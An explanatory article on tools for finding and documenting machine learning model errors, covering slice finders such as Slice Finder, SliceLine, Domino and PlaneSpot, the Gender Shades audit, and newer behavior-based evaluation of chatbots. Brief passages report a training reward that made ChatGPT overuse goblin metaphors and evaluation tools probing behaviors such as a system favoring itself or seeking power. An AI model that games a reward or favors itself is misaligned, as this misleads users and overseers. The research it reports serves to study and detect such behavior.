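# Tools for finding, documenting and reporting errors in machine learning models, compared with behavior-based evaluation

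## What counts as a model error, and how does a behavior differ from it?

Developers train a machine learning model on examples instead of writing out its rules, so when the model fails there is usually no faulty line of code to find. The failures also tend to cluster. A model that sorts animal photos may do well on almost everything but keep getting dogs in snow wrong, with little effect on its overall score. Since the late 2010s, researchers and companies have built several kinds of tools to catch such failures. Slice finders search a dataset for the groups where a model does worst. Hand-written tests check whether a model can do one particular thing. Model cards and system cards record what a developer knows about a model or product at release, and flaw and incident reports collect what goes wrong afterwards. A newer practice, behavior-based evaluation, describes what a system does in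 chosen situations, and it can be used even when nobody can say what the correct output would have been.

Most of the older tools are designed for predictive models, such as spam filters and tumor detectors, which output a label or number that someone can check against a known answer. The tools suit chatbots less well because most chatbot output isn't a label or number with a known answer.

### What an average hides

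To evaluate a predictive model, developers collect examples with known answers, train the model on most of them and hold out the rest as a test set. They then run the trained model on the test set and calculate the share of examples it gets right. This share is the model's accuracy, the most familiar aggregate metric, which is a single number that averages performance over the whole test set.

Training and test examples usually come from the same source, so the test set has the same gaps as the training data. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that the test score may then overstate how well the model will do in the world. Sometimes the two sets overlap, which can also inflate the score. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) trace the near-perfect scores of some skin tone classifiers partly to photos of the same person appearing in both sets,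 which lets a model memorize the face instead of learning the tone.

Averaging causes trouble even when the test set is clean. The example that later work keeps coming back to is Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photo whether a person is male or female. The existing face datasets were too lopsided for the purpose. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. So the two researchers built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled the skin type of each. The programs made these errors, in percent:

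| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The first column alone shows these products working about nine times in ten, and a company could cite that figure as proof that its product was ready to sell. The other columns show results for slices of the test set, which are subsets whose members share a property that someone can describe. These slices are defined by two labeled attributes, gender and skin type. A labeled attribute is a property recorded for each example, which an analyst can use to group the data. Most photo collections don't include labels for the attributes that matter.

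The arithmetic explains why the first column looks so mild. An aggregate error rate is a weighted average of the slice error rates, where each weight is the slice's share of the test set. For Microsoft:

0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3

The error rates belong to the model, but the weights belong to whoever assembled the photos. Apply the same four error rates to the mix of people in IJB-A, and Microsoft's aggregate error drops to about 2.2%, although darker-skinned women fare exactly as badly as before. (Real results on IJB-A would differ, since its photos are much less uniform than parliamentary portraits.)

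A slice can also be so coarse that it hides large differences within it. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but its error rate was 34.5% for darker-skinned women and 0.7% for darker-skinned men, the lowest of the four groups defined by skin type and gender.

A high error rate on a slice also doesn't show what caused the errors. The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, so photo quality might have been the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where image quality was consistent and skin types varied most, and the error rate for darker-skinned women was still between 23.8% and 36.0%. That subset included only 91 lighter-skinned people, but the result suggests that photo quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap. They left open whether skin type itself caused the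 errors or was correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. A follow-up, *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), started from the observation that most of the misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair, and tested whether hair length was the cause.

Similar gaps appear in newer products. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST tested six programs that estimate a person's age from a photo. Error rates were almost always higher for female faces, and a program that did well on some groups could do poorly on others. In May 2026, Biometric Update's article *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported smaller gaps among the newest entries. The data needed to detect these gaps is still incomplete. Matias and colleagues audited several widely used face datasets and found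 that darker skin tones were underrepresented. Labels for attributes such as skin tone can also be imprecise. On a ten-step scale, their own annotators chose the same skin tone only 38.8% of the time, though they came within one step of each other 88% of the time.

### Errors and behaviors

An error is an output that contradicts a known answer, so anyone who has the answer can identify an error from a single output. A behavior is something a system tends to do, wanted or not, such as flattering the user or asking permission before deleting a file. Identifying a behavior requires looking at many outputs.

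OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a behavior that can't be found by checking whether answers are correct. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. The words appeared in metaphors, so they didn't make any answer false, and a single one could be charming. An ordinary bug, by contrast, tends to lower a test score and be traceable to a specific change.

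Slicing responses by personality setting helped here too. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which gave the model written instructions to be playful. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as the rest of the traffic. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward used in training to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that reward favored answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting.

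The setting influences how ChatGPT behaves, which is a reason to treat it as a generative system and not only as a model. A generative system is a model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards, and it produces open-ended text, images or actions. Changing the instructions may change the system's behavior even when the model stays the same.

Some evaluation researchers call these tendencies propensities. Capability is what a system can do and propensity is what it tends to do, in the informal definition of Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. The two call for different mathematics. For capability, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in the theory of testing:

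P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while θ stays between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. (A is a scaling factor that sets the peak to 1.) Their example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a system does worse if it is reckless enough to choose the 1% chance or timid enough to choose the certain $10. An error rate has no ideal middle range, since its best value is always zero.

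The formula still needs a task with a successful outcome, because a tendency matters to it only in so far as it pulls the system towards or away from the right choice. It doesn't cover the goblins, since no number of them is correct. Tendencies are also hard to define precisely. Romero and colleagues wrote scoring guides for 28 of them, from risk aversion to need for power, and had one language model write questions that each targeted a set range of a tendency. A second language model, which saw the guide and the question but not the intended range, recovered both ends of that range for 30.5% of 8,374 questions. It came within one level at both ends for 83.2%, so the guides are informative, but the boundaries between levels are imprecise.

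Errors and behaviors overlap. Answering confidently without the facts is a behavior, and some of the answers will be errors while others will be right by luck. Classifying a third of darker-skinned women as men is also a behavior, and each instance can be identified as an error by checking it against the correct label. An output can also be correct and still be unwelcome. Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that from June 21, 2022, it would no longer offer new customers a feature that infers gender from a face. The company said it was concerned about misuse, such as stereotyping and discrimination, and a perfectly accurate classifier could be misused just as easily.

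### Two meanings of "behavioral evaluation"

The older meaning of "behavioral evaluation" comes from software engineering, where a black-box test checks what a program outputs for a given input and ignores how the program works inside. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2020. A tester picks a specific type of input and decides in advance what the model should do. For example, a model that rates the mood of a text should call "I didn't love the food" negative. Some checks don't need a correct answer for each sentence. If the tester swaps one city for another in a complaint about an airline, the model's rating should stay the same. *Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) also uses "behavioral evaluation" in this sense. The result is a pass or a fail, or a failure rate over many similar inputs.

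In the newer meaning, evaluators measure how often a generative system shows a tendency described in words. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open source tool from the AI company Anthropic, automates the whole procedure. A researcher describes a behavior, such as a system favoring itself when it has to choose between options. One AI model invents situations that might bring out the behavior and then plays the user. Each conversation or task is recorded in full as a transcript. A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's output against a written description, then rates how strongly the behavior appears in each transcript, from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

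Measuring a behavior does not involve an expected output. Gupta and colleagues call the absence of ground truth a key challenge, because the true rate of a behavior in a given model is generally unknown, so the measured rate can't be checked against it.

Behavior-based evaluation includes both older, hand-written behavioral tests and newer tools such as Bloom, but their results mean different things. A 20% failure rate on a behavioral test means the model did not do what the tester expected in one out of five cases. If Bloom reports 20%, a judge model saw the behavior in one out of five conversations that another model had set up to provoke it. The behavior could be far rarer in everyday use, and whether it is bad at all is a separate decision.

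### Four jobs: discovering, validating, documenting, reporting

People have to discover a failure before they can deal with it, and discovery yields only a suspicion. Slice finders discover possible failures by searching for them. In the case of the goblins, the suspicion came from user complaints and one researcher's hunch.

Validation shows that a suspected failure is systematic and has no more mundane explanation. The South African comparison and the count of mentions of goblins across ChatGPT's traffic were both forms of validation. Anthropic uses separate tools for discovery and validation. Petri, an automated auditor, searches broadly and may find behavior that nobody had thought to look for. Bloom then measures how widespread that behavior is.

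A finding helps the next user only if the documentation includes it. When Buolamwini and Gebru tested three face programs in 2017, the programs' documentation gave no results on any existing gender benchmark. Customers could not learn even the average error rate from it, let alone the rate for each group, some of which were higher. Model cards and system cards are meant to provide this information.

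In reporting, people who run into a failure tell the people who can fix it. The face study did this through a structured disclosure to the companies, and *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined what happened afterward. Within seven months of the audit, all three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The companies might have made some of those improvements anyway. But Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's and Kairos's overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%, similar to Microsoft's before the audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.37% and 22.50%.

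## How do slice finders search data that has labeled attributes?

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups they wanted to compare before they collected any photos, but developers often don't know which groups to check. A bank may record dozens of facts about each loan applicant, and its model may do worst on a combination nobody thought to check, such as self-employed renters in their thirties. When the data has labeled attributes, a slice finder can look for such combinations by grouping the records in many ways and comparing the groups' error rates.

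### Why nobody can check every group

*Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a table of 16 loan applicants. It lists each person's sex, age band and ethnicity, whether they repaid, and what the model predicted. The model's predictions are correct for 13 of the 16 applicants, or 81%. Grouping the table by sex shows that accuracy is 100% for the seven women and 67% for the nine men. Grouping it by both sex and age band shows that accuracy is only 50% for the four men aged 30 to 50.

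A slice's description either fixes an attribute at one value or leaves it open. A table with two sexes, three age bands and three ethnicities therefore has 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 slices, counting the whole table as one. Every further attribute multiplies the total. A table with 100 yes-or-no attributes has 3¹⁰⁰ slices, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) point out in *Divisi* that more than 1.3 million slices use at most three of those attributes.

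So a slice finder needs a way to skip most of the candidates. It also needs a definition of "worst", because sorting by error rate alone would fill the top of the list with tiny groups. A slice with one person in it always has an error rate of 0% or 100%.

### Slice Finder

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, which searches from broad groups to narrow ones. It first divides numeric attributes such as age into ranges and combines rare values. It then starts with slices that have a single condition, such as "married" or "has a doctorate", and compares each one with the rest of the data.

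The comparison uses loss instead of a plain count of errors. Loss is a penalty for each row, and it grows as the model gives less probability to the true answer, so a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. Slice Finder converts the difference in loss into an effect size:

φ = √2 × (L₁ − L₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

L₁ is the average loss inside the slice and L₂ the average outside it, while σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of those losses. An effect size of 1 means the two averages differ by one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

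The choice of comparison group affects a slice's effect size. Chung and colleagues tested Slice Finder on the UCI Census data, a standard practice dataset, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.45 for people in professional occupations. Yet men had the larger effect size, 0.28 against 0.18, because they were compared with women, whose average loss was only 0.22.

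Slices that reach a chosen effect size join a queue, with the broadest first. Slice Finder then checks whether each difference could be luck, using Welch's t-test:

t = (L₁ − L₂) / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of rows inside and outside the slice. The denominator shrinks as these numbers grow, so the same difference is stronger evidence in a large slice than in a small one.

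Slice Finder reports a slice if it passes both checks. If the slice fails either one, Slice Finder adds another condition, so "married" might become "married and has a doctorate", and runs the checks again. It doesn't subdivide slices it has already reported, since their subgroups would be smaller and harder to describe. The search stops once it has found as many slices as the user asked for.

### The multiple-testing problem

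Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, a test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing is wrong. Eight independent tests have a 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a hundred have a 99% chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This requires knowing the number in advance, and it makes each test very strict when there are many.

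Slice Finder uses alpha-investing instead. The method starts with an allowance for error, uses some of it on each test, and regains some whenever a slice passes the test. This keeps the expected number of false alarms below a set fraction of the expected number of findings. Slice Finder risks its whole allowance on every test, which works well only if the real problems come up early. Chung and colleagues expect them to, because Slice Finder tests the largest slices first.

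On the census data, the top five slices were people married to a civilian spouse (14,065 people, with an effect size of 0.58), husbands (12,463), wives (1,406), and people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103 (94) or $4,386 (67). The first slice consists largely of the husbands and wives in the next two. Slice Finder reports all three because it removes a slice as a repeat only if its description adds conditions to one already reported, and "husband" is a different description from "married to a civilian spouse", not a longer version of it.

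Nobody knows all the problem slices in a real dataset, so Chung and colleagues created some by picking slices at random and flipping the correct answers for about half the rows in each. They then checked whether the program could find these slices. It did better than a decision tree, which can't return overlapping groups, and much better than clustering similar rows. This is good evidence that the search works, but not that its results help anyone fix a model. The researchers left a user study for later.

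Slice Finder also scored 0.88 for agreement with its full results when it ran on only 1/128 of the census rows, about 230 people. The score is based on how many people the two sets of slices share, so it mostly reflects the broad slices. A slice of 94 people in the full data would have about one member in the sample.

### SliceLine

The rule against subdividing reported slices has a cost. In the loan table, a program that reported men, at 67% accuracy, would never get to men aged 30 to 50, at 50%. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, make this objection, and add that Slice Finder can't guarantee that it has found the worst slices. Their program gives every slice one score and returns the K slices with the highest scores:

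score = α(e₁/e − 1) − (1 − α)(n/n₁ − 1)

The first term compares the slice's average error, e₁, with the overall average, e. The second penalizes small slices by comparing the total number of rows, n, with the number in the slice, n₁. The user balances the two terms by choosing the weight α. The whole dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine reports only slices that score higher.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 rows and an average error of 10%, and α is 0.95, the weight used in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments. Slice A has 400 rows and an error rate of 25%, and slice B has 100 rows and an error rate of 40%.

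A: 0.95 × (2.5 − 1) − 0.05 × (25 − 1) = 1.425 − 1.2 = 0.225

B: 0.95 × (4 − 1) − 0.05 × (100 − 1) = 2.85 − 4.95 = −2.1

SliceLine would leave out slice B, although the model is wrong four times as often there as it is on average. Luck is not a plausible explanation for B. A random group of 100 rows would have about 10 errors, give or take 3, and B has 40. Slice Finder's measures, with a loss of 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer, would put B well above the usual thresholds:

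| Slice | Rows | Error rate | Effect size | t | Score at α = 0.95 | Score at α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 25% | 0.42 | 7.1 | 0.225 | 1.245 |
| B | 100 | 40% | 0.75 | 6.2 | −2.1 | 1.98 |

So the size penalty does more than screen out flukes. It also sets how much a group has to matter to the overall result before SliceLine will mention it. Rearranging the formula shows where the bar is:

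score = (n/n₁) × (αf − (1 − α)) − (2α − 1)

Here f is the share of all the model's errors that fall inside the slice. At α = 0.95, a slice with less than 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, of the errors can't score above zero, however high its error rate. Slice B has 40 of the 1,000 errors, or 4%. Scaling up the dataset doesn't change the score. In a test set of a million rows, a group of 10,000 people with a 40% error rate would also score −2.1.

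Raising the weight to 0.99 puts B ahead of A, as the last column shows. No slice can score above zero at the seemingly neutral weight of 0.5, because it would have to contain more errors than the whole dataset. Anyone worried about small groups should therefore try several weights.

### How SliceLine searches quickly

Adding a condition to a slice can only remove rows, so its average error may go up, but its size and total number of errors can't. Suppose a slice in the example has 1,000 rows and 50 errors, which is 5% of the total. None of its subgroups can have more than 50 errors, so none can score above zero, and SliceLine can discard them all without evaluating them on the data.

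A slice with three conditions has three parents, each with one condition fewer, and it can't be larger or contain more errors than any of them. SliceLine uses these limits to calculate the highest score each candidate slice could have. It skips the slice if that score is zero or less, or no better than the K-th best score so far. It also skips any slice with fewer rows than the larger of 32 or 1% of the data.

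SliceLine evaluates the remaining candidates with matrix multiplication. It rewrites the table as zeros and ones, with a column for each attribute value, and encodes each slice the same way. Multiplying the two matrices counts how many of each slice's conditions each row meets. A Hispanic man aged 30 to 50 meets both conditions of "male, 30 to 50" but only one of "male, European", so he belongs only to the first slice. Simple sums then give the size and total error of every slice, and machine learning software can already spread this kind of arithmetic across many processors.

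On the census data, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search slices with up to three conditions. Chung and colleagues had reported more than 100 seconds for Slice Finder with a single worker, but SliceLine ran on a server with 112 virtual cores, so the hardware probably accounts for part of the difference. In the largest test, a cluster of computers searched a day of advertising click logs, with 192 million rows and almost 76 million attribute values, in under 45 minutes. Only 209 of those values were common enough to meet the minimum size, and the search ignored the rest. On three other datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop the search at three or four conditions, so it was guaranteed to find the worst slices only among those within that limit.

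*Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates* (Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm, 2025) describes a later version of SliceLine that reuses earlier results when the data changes. This version runs up to about ten times faster than rerunning the search from scratch.

### Does a slice finder need significance tests?

SliceLine does not test slices for statistical significance. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely when slices have to be large, the list is short and a person inspects it. In *AutoSlicer*, Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C. (2022) see the lack of any measure of uncertainty as a weakness. Their program, built at Google, recalculates each slice's result on 20 random resamplings of the data and keeps the slices that pass a significance threshold of 0.01.

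However, the threshold is the same no matter how many slices the program tests. One exhaustive run on the census data involved 63,861 candidates and returned 303 slices. With that many tests, a 0.01 threshold could let through hundreds of slices even if the model had no weak groups, so some of the 303 may well be flukes.

Divisi, the program from Sivaraman and colleagues, splits the data in two, searches one part, and measures the slices it finds on the other, where a lucky result should shrink back towards the average. This seems the most practical way to guard against lucky results, since it doesn't depend on counting tests. The protection is incomplete because users can keep re-ranking the slices by their results on the second part, and each re-ranking is another chance to pick a fluke.

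Divisi also saves time by picking a small number of rows, 100 by default, and considering only slices that contain at least one of them. A reasonably large slice is likely to contain one of these rows. On a dataset of reviews with 2,000 attributes, this method was up to 100 times faster than a search like Slice Finder's.

### Letting a person pick the slices

Other tools leave the choice of groups to the user. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019), by Google researchers, describes a visual program that lets users split results by one or two attributes. It handles about 100,000 rows of tabular data on an ordinary laptop. Users can also edit a single row and run the model again, for example to see whether an applicant would have got the loan with a slightly higher income.

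One researcher, studying a model already in use, found a bug by editing attribute values. The bug had gone unnoticed for some time. Changing one particular attribute never changed the model's prediction, although that attribute should have mattered a great deal, because faulty code was keeping it from reaching the model. This behavior would have been visible even without correct answers to compare against.

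*FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) is a more specialized tool for checking whether a model treats groups of people fairly. The user selects attributes such as race and sex, and the program plots every resulting group on several measures at once. The paper's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Among people who weren't arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 29% overall and 43% of African-American men as medium or high risk.

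FairVis can also suggest groups by clustering similar rows and describing each cluster by the attributes that vary least within it. One suggestion was a cluster of 249 people, mostly white women charged with a felony, with a false positive rate of 39%. A user looking only for bias against Black defendants might not have checked that group. Both of the paper's examples involve an imaginary user, so they show what the program can do but don't test how well people use it.

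People who pick their own slices tend to pick ones they already suspect are problematic. One analyst whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed had thousands of medical diagnosis codes to choose from and kept those already known to involve disparities. In a later study, 13 data scientists thought aloud while trying Divisi, and they particularly valued seeing attributes they hadn't expected to matter. The study didn't measure whether they found more real problems than they would have with another tool.

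### What the table leaves out

Whether a program or a person chooses the slices, their quality is limited by the recorded attributes. *BehaviorBox* (2025) makes this point about early slice finders, which needed someone to record the right categories beforehand. If the loan table had no column for sex, searching it could not reveal that the model performs poorly on men. When photos or text lack such columns, someone can add them by hand, such as by noting which photos of rooms contain chairs, or a tool such as Domino can group similar inputs without labels.

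How a slice finder prepares the columns also affects which failures it can find. If a model fails only on 18-year-olds, grouping ages 18 to 25 will dilute the failure. Combining rare values into "other" can hide a small group completely.

As in the face study, finding a weak slice doesn't reveal the cause. Some groups are harder to predict than others. Cabrera and colleagues note that if 95% of a group has the same true answer, a model can reach 95% accuracy there by giving that answer every time. That strategy doesn't work in a group that splits evenly, so a gap in accuracy between the two groups doesn't prove that either was neglected in training. For the cluster of 249 people, they guess that either the group was too small to have much influence on training or the model was too simple to capture the differences within it. These causes call for different remedies, but the error rate doesn't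 show which one applies.

Editing individual rows can help narrow down why a model does badly on a slice. On the same kind of census data in which Slice Finder had flagged capital gains of $3,103 and $4,386, Wexler and colleagues found that a neural network had learned to treat a small capital gain, but not a gain of zero, as a sign of low income. When they raised one person's gain from $3,411 to $20,000, the network's estimated probability of a high income rose from 34% to 99%. Slice Finder had tested a different type of model, so this pattern may not explain its slices, but someone could check whether it does.

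Godfrey and colleagues describe other methods, which slice the training data and estimate how a model would change if it were trained without a particular slice. In their example, the records of federal employees, most of them men, mistakenly list household income, so the model learns to overestimate what men earn. Removing those records would reduce the bias, which suggests that they are one of its causes.

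## How are error groups found in images and text without labeled attributes, and are they real?

A slice finder for tables needs columns to search, and a collection of X-rays may have none that record the relevant attributes. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) give the example of models that detect collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. It then makes frequent mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. The hospital's data may not record which X-rays show a drain.

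Slice discovery programs look for error groups without using labeled attributes. They return sets of photos or texts, and a person or a second model has to work out what the members of each set have in common. A set described as "giraffes with zebras" may contain only a few of the photos that fit that description, and the model being tested may do fine on the rest. Tables avoid this risk because a slice such as "men aged 30 to 50" contains every man in that age range.

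### Spotlight: one region at a time

Slice discovery usually starts by turning each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. These embeddings can come from the model being tested. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the last hidden layer, just before the output, tends to produce similar numbers for similar inputs.

In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) search this space for a region where the model's average loss is high. The region has a center and a setting τ that controls its width, and each input gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the center:

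weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

The program moves and resizes the region to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. To keep the region from shrinking to the few worst examples, the weights must add up to a minimum size, which d'Eon and colleagues set at 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. After finding a region, the program discounts the losses there and searches again.

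For a model that guesses gender from faces, the first five regions contained mostly faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The program had no labels for age or race. For a model that rates the mood of Amazon reviews, the first region contained reviews in Spanish. The model was trained only on English sentences and consistently classified these reviews as negative. Sorting the reviews by loss would have been less useful because almost all of the highest-loss reviews were mislabeled, such as scathing reviews with four- or five-star ratings.

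The researchers themselves looked at each region and decided what its members shared. They could confirm the age and race patterns with the dataset's labels, but the dataset had no label for "faces in profile."

### Domino: embed, slice, describe

Domino takes its embeddings from a separate model trained on images paired with text. For everyday photos, it uses CLIP, which places a photo of a snowy street close to the words "a snowy street". For X-rays and brain-wave recordings, Eyuboglu and colleagues used similar models trained on medical data.

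The second step sorts the inputs into clusters by three things at once: where they lie in the embedding space, their true label and the model's prediction. It does this with a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clusters and estimates how likely each input is to belong to each one. An input's fit with cluster j is

P(j) × P(position | j) × P(true label | j)^γ × P(prediction | j)^γ

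Without the last two factors, Domino would group photos by resemblance alone. Suppose a bird detector has learned to rely on the sky. Photos of birds in the sky and photos of empty sky may lie close together, but the empty skies that the model gets wrong have the true label "no bird" and the prediction "bird", so Domino can separate them from the bird photos. Raising γ gives the type of error more weight relative to resemblance.

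In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and looks for the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. Without the subtraction, a cluster of photos of dogs in snow would probably match "dog". Subtracting the average embedding for dog photos leaves whatever sets these photos apart from the others.

To test this method, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with planted slices, which are groups on which the model does poorly and whose members are known in advance. Some groups were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and others let the model rely on a coincidental feature, like the chest drain. Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday images, its top phrase for a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of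 cases, depending on the type of slice.

This was a clear advance, but Domino still missed nearly two-thirds of the planted slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security. On everyday images with a coincidental feature, a crude baseline that sorted examples only by true label and prediction did better than Domino's clustering. In such cases most errors of one type probably have the same cause, so clustering has little left to separate.

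### PlaneSpot, and how well planted slices predict real ones

PlaneSpot, from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* by Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), uses the activations of the tested model's last hidden layer. It compresses them into two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the resulting points. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so groups that are both large and error-prone come first.

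Plumb and colleagues first compared the programs on artificial images of simple shapes, using models that had to say whether a square was present. They created weak groups by mislabeling certain training images, so they knew every group there was to find. They then repeated the exercise with photos from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. These are the average shares of planted groups that three of the programs recovered:

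| Program | Artificial images | Real photos |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |

All three did much worse on real photos, even though Plumb and colleagues used a looser definition of success there. A group counted as found if it overlapped with the program's output by at least 80% on artificial images, but only 50% on photos.

The programs also recovered a smaller share of the weak groups when a model had two or three instead of one, and they often merged separate groups. Earlier benchmarks mostly planted a single group per model, so their results were probably too optimistic. It is also unclear whether groups created by mislabeling behave like those that arise naturally.

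### What people learn from the slices

Planted slices show whether a program can find a group that researchers already know about, but not whether someone who looks at the output will form a true belief about the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested the latter in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, using a model with natural errors.

Johnson and colleagues studied a model that detected objects in COCO photos, focusing on five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four random sets of photos in which the model had missed the object, for a total of 60 slices.

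The 15 participants were computer science students with some background in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, drawn from all three sources, without knowing the source of each. A slice appeared as a grid of 20 photos, with red borders around the model's errors. Participants wrote down one group on which they thought the model did badly, such as "people feeding a giraffe", marked the photos that fit, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people saw each slice, and the study collected 180 hypotheses in total.

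Johnson and colleagues then checked each hypothesis on a new sample of photos. They used CLIP to rank photos of the object by similarity to the participant's description, then went through the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. During this check, they didn't know which program had produced the slice or how the model had done on the photos. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching photos than on 100 typical photos of the same object.

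They found the required minimum of 15 matching photos for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and left out the other 44. Some of those 44 may have described rare groups, which are among the hardest for developers to find by other means.

The first column of results below comes from this main check. The other two come from variations the researchers ran to see how much the method mattered.

| Source of the photos | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photos of the object | Correct, alternative search for matching photos |
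|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Looking at random errors produced a correct hypothesis about a third of the time, and looking at Domino's slices did so about twice as often. In the main check, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, so PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could be due to chance. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino on planted groups in real photos, which is a reason not to choose a tool by benchmark score alone.

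The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose the comparison photos. CLIP seems to rank photos higher when the object is easy to see. The model recognized the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all broccoli photos. Comparing the hypothesized groups with all photos of the object therefore made most of them look less weak, so fewer hypotheses passed. The alternative search selected photos that matched the description better than the object's name, and these were harder for the model.

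Domino came first and random errors last under all three methods, so the order is much more trustworthy than the 73% figure. Only 15 people wrote the hypotheses, 12 each, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported standard errors of about 7 to 8 points.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Researchers had often judged slice discovery by coherence, meaning how well the members of a slice fit a single description. Both programs did well by that standard. Participants marked about 13 of the 20 photos as fitting their description, compared with 9 for random errors, and found the programs' slices easier to describe.

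But a coherent slice was no more likely than a less coherent one to lead to a correct hypothesis. Among the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the correlation between the number of matching photos and correctness was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. When at least 15 photos matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two programs overall.

An example from Plumb and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose there are 200 photos of zebras with people, and the model recognizes the zebra in 180 of them, or 90%, which is its usual rate for zebras. A program that looks for errors may return the other 20 as a slice. The obvious but wrong hypothesis from that slice is that the model can't recognize zebras when people are around.

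Domino's design makes this more likely. Because it clusters by prediction as well as appearance, it can separate zebras the model missed from very similar ones the model recognized. A person looking at the slice then sees the failures but not the successes that would disprove the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for such counterexamples. Several participants had asked to see how the model did on more photos than the 20 in the grid.

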